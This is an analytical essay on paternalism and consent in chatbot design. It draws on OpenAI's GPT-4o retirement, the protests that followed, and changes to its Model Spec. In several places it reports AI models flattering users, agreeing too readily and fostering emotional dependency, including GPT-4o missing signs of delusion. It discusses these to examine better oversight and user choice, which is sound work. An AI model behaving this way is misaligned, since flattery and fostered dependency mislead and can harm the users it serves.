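Reflective endorsement is a better standard than a thumbs up because it allows for mistakes the person would recognise on reflection. But unless someone asks the person, the developer or the model has to guess what they would endorse. After thinking about it, the widower might say he would rather have his evening conversations than join a club. A model that assumes everyone would eventually choose the club substitutes its own judgment for his. A developer who uses this standard respects him only if his considered answer can go against the developer's expectations.

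Both documents describe intended behavior. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow its rules, so users can't infer from a model's flattery that OpenAI wanted it, or assume that a rule against flattery prevents it.

### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI faced these questions in practice on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. It presented the change as a simplification that replaced a list of models with one system. Many users protested online. Some said the new model was worse at creative writing or broke their workflows, some found it cold, and some described losing a friend.

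Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on in their work. In January 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT about two weeks later, on 13 February, and users protested again. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

Some users complained of a loss that anyone could verify. If a novelist had spent months refining instructions for GPT-4o and they produced worse chapters with GPT-5, running the same instructions on both models would show it. Users were also right to complain about having no notice, regardless of which model was better, because people had organised their work around a product that disappeared overnight. Those who missed the old model's warmth had lost something real too. They know best which tone they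 like, and liking a warm one doesn't suggest they are confused.

The grief is harder to interpret. When somebody says "I have lost a friend", that is good evidence that they are in pain, but it doesn't show whether the relationship was good for them. A person whom GPT-4o had helped through a bad year would miss it, and so would a person who had stopped seeing friends because of it. If both are equally likely to protest, a protest gives OpenAI no evidence about which kind of user sent it. The model may also have both helped and harmed the same user, by relieving their loneliness every night while making it less likely to end.

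OpenAI had some reason for concern. In its post about what it was optimising for, published three days before GPT-5 launched, OpenAI acknowledged rare instances in which GPT-4o had failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. That is evidence about the model's effect on some users, but it doesn't show that the people who protested were among them. Treating their protests as a symptom would also leave them no way to refute the claim, which is the kind of reasoning that critics of paternalism object to.

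OpenAI's own conduct doesn't settle the matter either. If it removed the model in August to protect dependent users, selling access to subscribers a few days later made little sense, because paying doesn't make anyone less vulnerable. If it removed the model for other reasons, the removal wasn't a judgement about users' welfare, and its critics were objecting to an ordinary business decision. The share of users who chose GPT-4o doesn't measure how much the model mattered to them. The figure of 0.1% also understates how often people chose it when they could, because most users didn't pay and so didn't have the option. If one user in twenty had the option, a number picked only for illustration, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice.

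Better evidence would have to come from what happened to people afterwards. People who had been dependent might feel worse for a few weeks and then see more of their friends, while people who had lost useful support might still be worse off months later. August provided a rough comparison, since subscribers got the model back and other users didn't, but the two groups probably differ in other ways. OpenAI could instead have asked for volunteers, chosen at random who lost access first, and asked both groups about their mood, work and social lives over several months. Without a study like that, the protests are strong evidence that the change hurt people, but they don't show much about whether keeping GPT-4o would have been good for them.

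Advance notice, a long transition and a way to export old conversations would have helped both the novelist and the grieving user. OpenAI could have offered all three without first deciding which user was dependent.

### Between obeying and overriding

The simplest alternative to overriding users is to let them choose the model's personality. OpenAI has moved in this direction. Its October 2026 *Model Spec* drops most of the detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences more closely, according to the German article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026). A setting also affects only the person who chose it, while a thumbs up used in general training can change the model for everyone.

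But somebody has to decide what counts as style. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI removed passages on kindness and loving humanity as part of this change, although they were more than style. A setting labelled "friendly" raises the same problem. Users can safely have the final say if it changes only the model's tone, which didn't affect how right participants felt in Cheng and colleagues' study. But if it also makes the model agree more often, users have consented to something the label didn't mention.

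Informed consent would require the company to describe the effect. A menu could offer "warm, but will tell you when it disagrees" separately from "supportive, and will rarely challenge you", with a note that people tend to feel surer they are right after talking to the second kind. The *Model Spec* gives a useful example of seeking consent during a conversation, in which a frustrated user says they don't want to hear both sides. The model explains that balance is its default, switches to the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation, and mentions that they can ask for this in future. The user then knows what has changed and can choose to reverse it.

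Consent to blunt answers has a different weakness, because people may want honesty in general but resent it when they get it. If a user has chosen blunt feedback and then gives a harsh critique a thumbs down, the company should ask whether they want to change the setting rather than treat the rating as a withdrawal of the choice. A person can sensibly choose the setting when calm and keep it when upset, as long as they can still change it when they mean to.

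Users can't consent in advance to every disagreement, so the model also needs a way to disagree without taking over the decision. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes that an AI adviser should state its view directly, give its reason and move on. The decision is the user's, so the adviser should still help if the user wants it to, unless helping would violate its rules against harm. The proposal recommends that the adviser be more willing to disagree when the stakes are high, and hold back when the user would find the comment preachy or irrelevant. In the resignation letter example, the model would warn the user once and then write the letter.

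Published rules partly answer the objection that users can't see or contest the company's judgement. OpenAI argues that they let people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake, and that any change to them has to be explicit. The company says it has revised its rules in response to public criticism. But its own staff approve the final text, so users can object to a rule but can't overturn it. Users also can't learn from a published rule against sycophancy which thumbs ratings the company discarded, or why. A company could also publish the kinds of reaction it discounts, the evidence that they were mistaken, and what would make it count them again. The last item would answer the charge that no complaint could ever prove the company wrong.

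Outside review is a stronger check only if the reviewers are independent. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this work reduced responses falling short of the company's desired behaviour by 65 to 80%. The experts presumably improved the standard, but the figure measures success by OpenAI's own standard. It can't show whether users in distress were better off or would have agreed with that standard. The choice of experts can also affect the result, as the disagreements among Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists suggest. To test for paternalism, reviewers would need to see cases in which the company overruled its users, hear from those users, and be free to publish conclusions the company dislikes.

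### Where consent can't settle the matter

All of these options assume that the user can make the choice. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for people aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. A fourteen-year-old can clearly ask for a chatbot that always agrees, but the company isn't obliged to provide one. The same goes for an adult with a delusion who asks the model to stop raising doubts, since the delusion may be the reason for the request. This exception has to stay narrow and rest on evidence about the particular person, such as signs of delusion in the conversation. Otherwise, a company could declare anyone who disagrees with it incapable of choosing.

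The other limit applies to capable adults too, because users can accept risks for themselves but not for other people. The widower can choose a chatbot that always takes his side. But if he asks it to write to his daughter and accuse her of neglect, his choice of setting doesn't mean that she has consented to an unfair letter. If the model hesitates, it may be protecting the daughter rather than him, so its hesitation isn't paternalistic.

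Developers' firmest rules cover only part of this. OpenAI reserves its hard limits mostly for catastrophic risks, physical harm and illegal acts, and an unkind letter is none of these. The October 2026 version of its Model Spec adds a broader value, care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social norms. But Mowshowitz also notes that the new version moves the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level. Under that rule in the 2025 text, the model was supposed to prefer actions that cause little disruption to users and non-users. Users can now explicitly override it, although the non-users it protects have no say in the conversation.

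Banning harsh letters would be a poor solution, because sometimes the daughter really has neglected her father. The model can help him say what he saw and how it affected him, point out which accusations rest on guesses about her motives, and let him decide whether to send the letter. If he gives that answer a thumbs down because he wanted something crueller, the company can set the rating aside without claiming to know what is good for him better than he does.
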